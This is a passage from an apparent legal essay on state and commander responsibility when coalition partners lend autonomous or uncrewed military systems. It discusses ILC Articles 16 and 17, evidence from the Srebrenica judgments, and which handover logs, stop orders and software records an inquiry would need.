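Goddard describes two limits on Article 16. First, the helping state must know the circumstances of the act, and the ILC's commentary also requires that it intend to facilitate the act. Second, the act must be unlawful for both states. A nation that has banned a weapon therefore does not breach Article 16 by helping an ally that can lawfully use it, though the treaty that bans the weapon may also forbid such help.

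An owner that lends a vessel for surveillance would probably not be complicit in the first unlawful strike that uses the vessel's radar tracks. If the owner learns what happened and keeps supplying mission data for more such strikes, denying knowledge will be much harder. Goddard notes that a state might arguably escape responsibility by not asking what its partner is doing. This gives owners another reason not to ask, so the lending agreement should require the operator to report every use outside the agreed tasks.

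Article 17, set out in the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*, covers a state that directs and controls another state in committing an unlawful act. It could apply to a coalition's lead nation if that nation controlled a partner's conduct, knew the circumstances and was bound by the rule the partner broke.

### The commander's own liability

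Individuals can face criminal charges whether or not a state is responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders may be liable for foreseeable crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent.

In the preface to the NATO Legal Gazette's *Legal Aspects of Innovation* (2020), Geoffrey and Gary Corn, two retired US Army lawyers, argue that this doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. It assumes that commanders shape their soldiers' judgement through training and discipline, but an autonomous weapon's reasoning is developed before the commander receives it. They suggest that liability may have to shift to whoever validated and fielded the weapon.

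In a coalition, that person may be an official of the owning nation whom the commander has never met. Shifting responsibility to that official makes sense for a hidden fault in recognition software, which no commander could have found. It makes less sense when a commander sends a weapon into a crowded harbour after its owner has approved it only for the open sea, because the commander made that decision and should answer for it.

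A NATO commander cannot punish a foreign crew but can report the crew to its government. Officers in the same headquarters may face different courts, because the International Criminal Court could try nationals of its member states wherever they serve.

### Records for an inquiry

The Srebrenica judgments relied heavily on documents. A fax of 13 July 1995 named the Dutch general Cees Nicolai as negotiator for both the Dutch government and the UN force. Dutchbat's commander then wrote to the Bosnian Serb general about a message "from the authorities of the Netherlands". Both documents helped persuade the appeal court that the government was giving orders. The minister's instruction about the men was less well documented. Nicolai said he had passed it to Dutchbat's commander, who never confirmed this.

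A claim can fail for lack of evidence. In the later case, the relatives had to prove that the Dutch state had control, but the appeal court could not establish whether the government had given instructions about the battalion's blocking positions.

An uncrewed system records far more than a battalion did in 1995, but several parties hold the records.

| Record | What it can establish | Likely holder |
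|---|---|---|
| Transfer letters and tasking orders | Who set the mission, and with what authority | NATO headquarters and the contributing governments |
| Handover log | Which station had control, including refused requests and overrides | The control stations and the vehicle |
| Software version and settings | Whether a recent change caused the behaviour | The owning nation and its supplier |
| Caveats in force | Whether a nation had barred the task | Each government |
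| Stop orders | Who sent them, when they arrived and what the system did | The duty officers, the stations and the vehicle |
| Video, radar and alarms | What each person with a stop control could see | The operating nation, and anyone who received the feed |

All these records need timestamps from the same clock. Accounts of the Patriot case disagree about how long the crew had to decide, and a difference like that could change the finding on whether there was time to stop the system. Duty officers should also record decisions not to stop a system, because an empty log doesn't show whether an officer judged the danger to be small or failed to notice it.

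Secrecy will prevent investigators from bringing some records together. A government that shares classified information normally decides who else may see it. The operating nation's investigators might have the handover log but not the owner's caveats, and the supplier might refuse to release its source code. An international team cleared to read all of this might still be unable to show it to a court hearing a victim's claim. Governments may also be tempted to classify a record because it is embarrassing.

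The parties can reduce these problems before the operation starts:

- They name a joint inquiry team, with cleared members from each nation, and list the records it may read.
- They exchange a digital fingerprint of each day's logs. This short code reveals any later change to a file without disclosing its contents.
- They prepare a version of the caveats and stop orders that a court may see, giving times and posts but no sensitive reasons.
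- They keep the records for decades. The Dutch courts were still ruling on the events of July 1995 in July 2019.
- They agree that when they divide compensation, a party that withholds a record loses the point the record could have settled.

Suppose one of the six cable-patrol vessels rams a fishing boat while following a freighter through C's waters, in breach of duties that A and B both owe to C. B would be the most likely to answer, because its crew was at the controls. NATO might share responsibility if the maritime commander had ordered the vessel to follow so closely. A lent no crew, and the collision would probably not count as A's act just because its duty officer could have ordered a stop and didn't. However, A could answer for its own conduct if its engineers had carelessly reduced the vessel's safe distance, or if it had a duty to act and the officer ignored an alarm. To establish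 which of these happened, investigators would need the commander's tasking order, B's control log, A's software records and the duty officer's call log. A, B and NATO should therefore agree before the patrol that a joint team may read all four.
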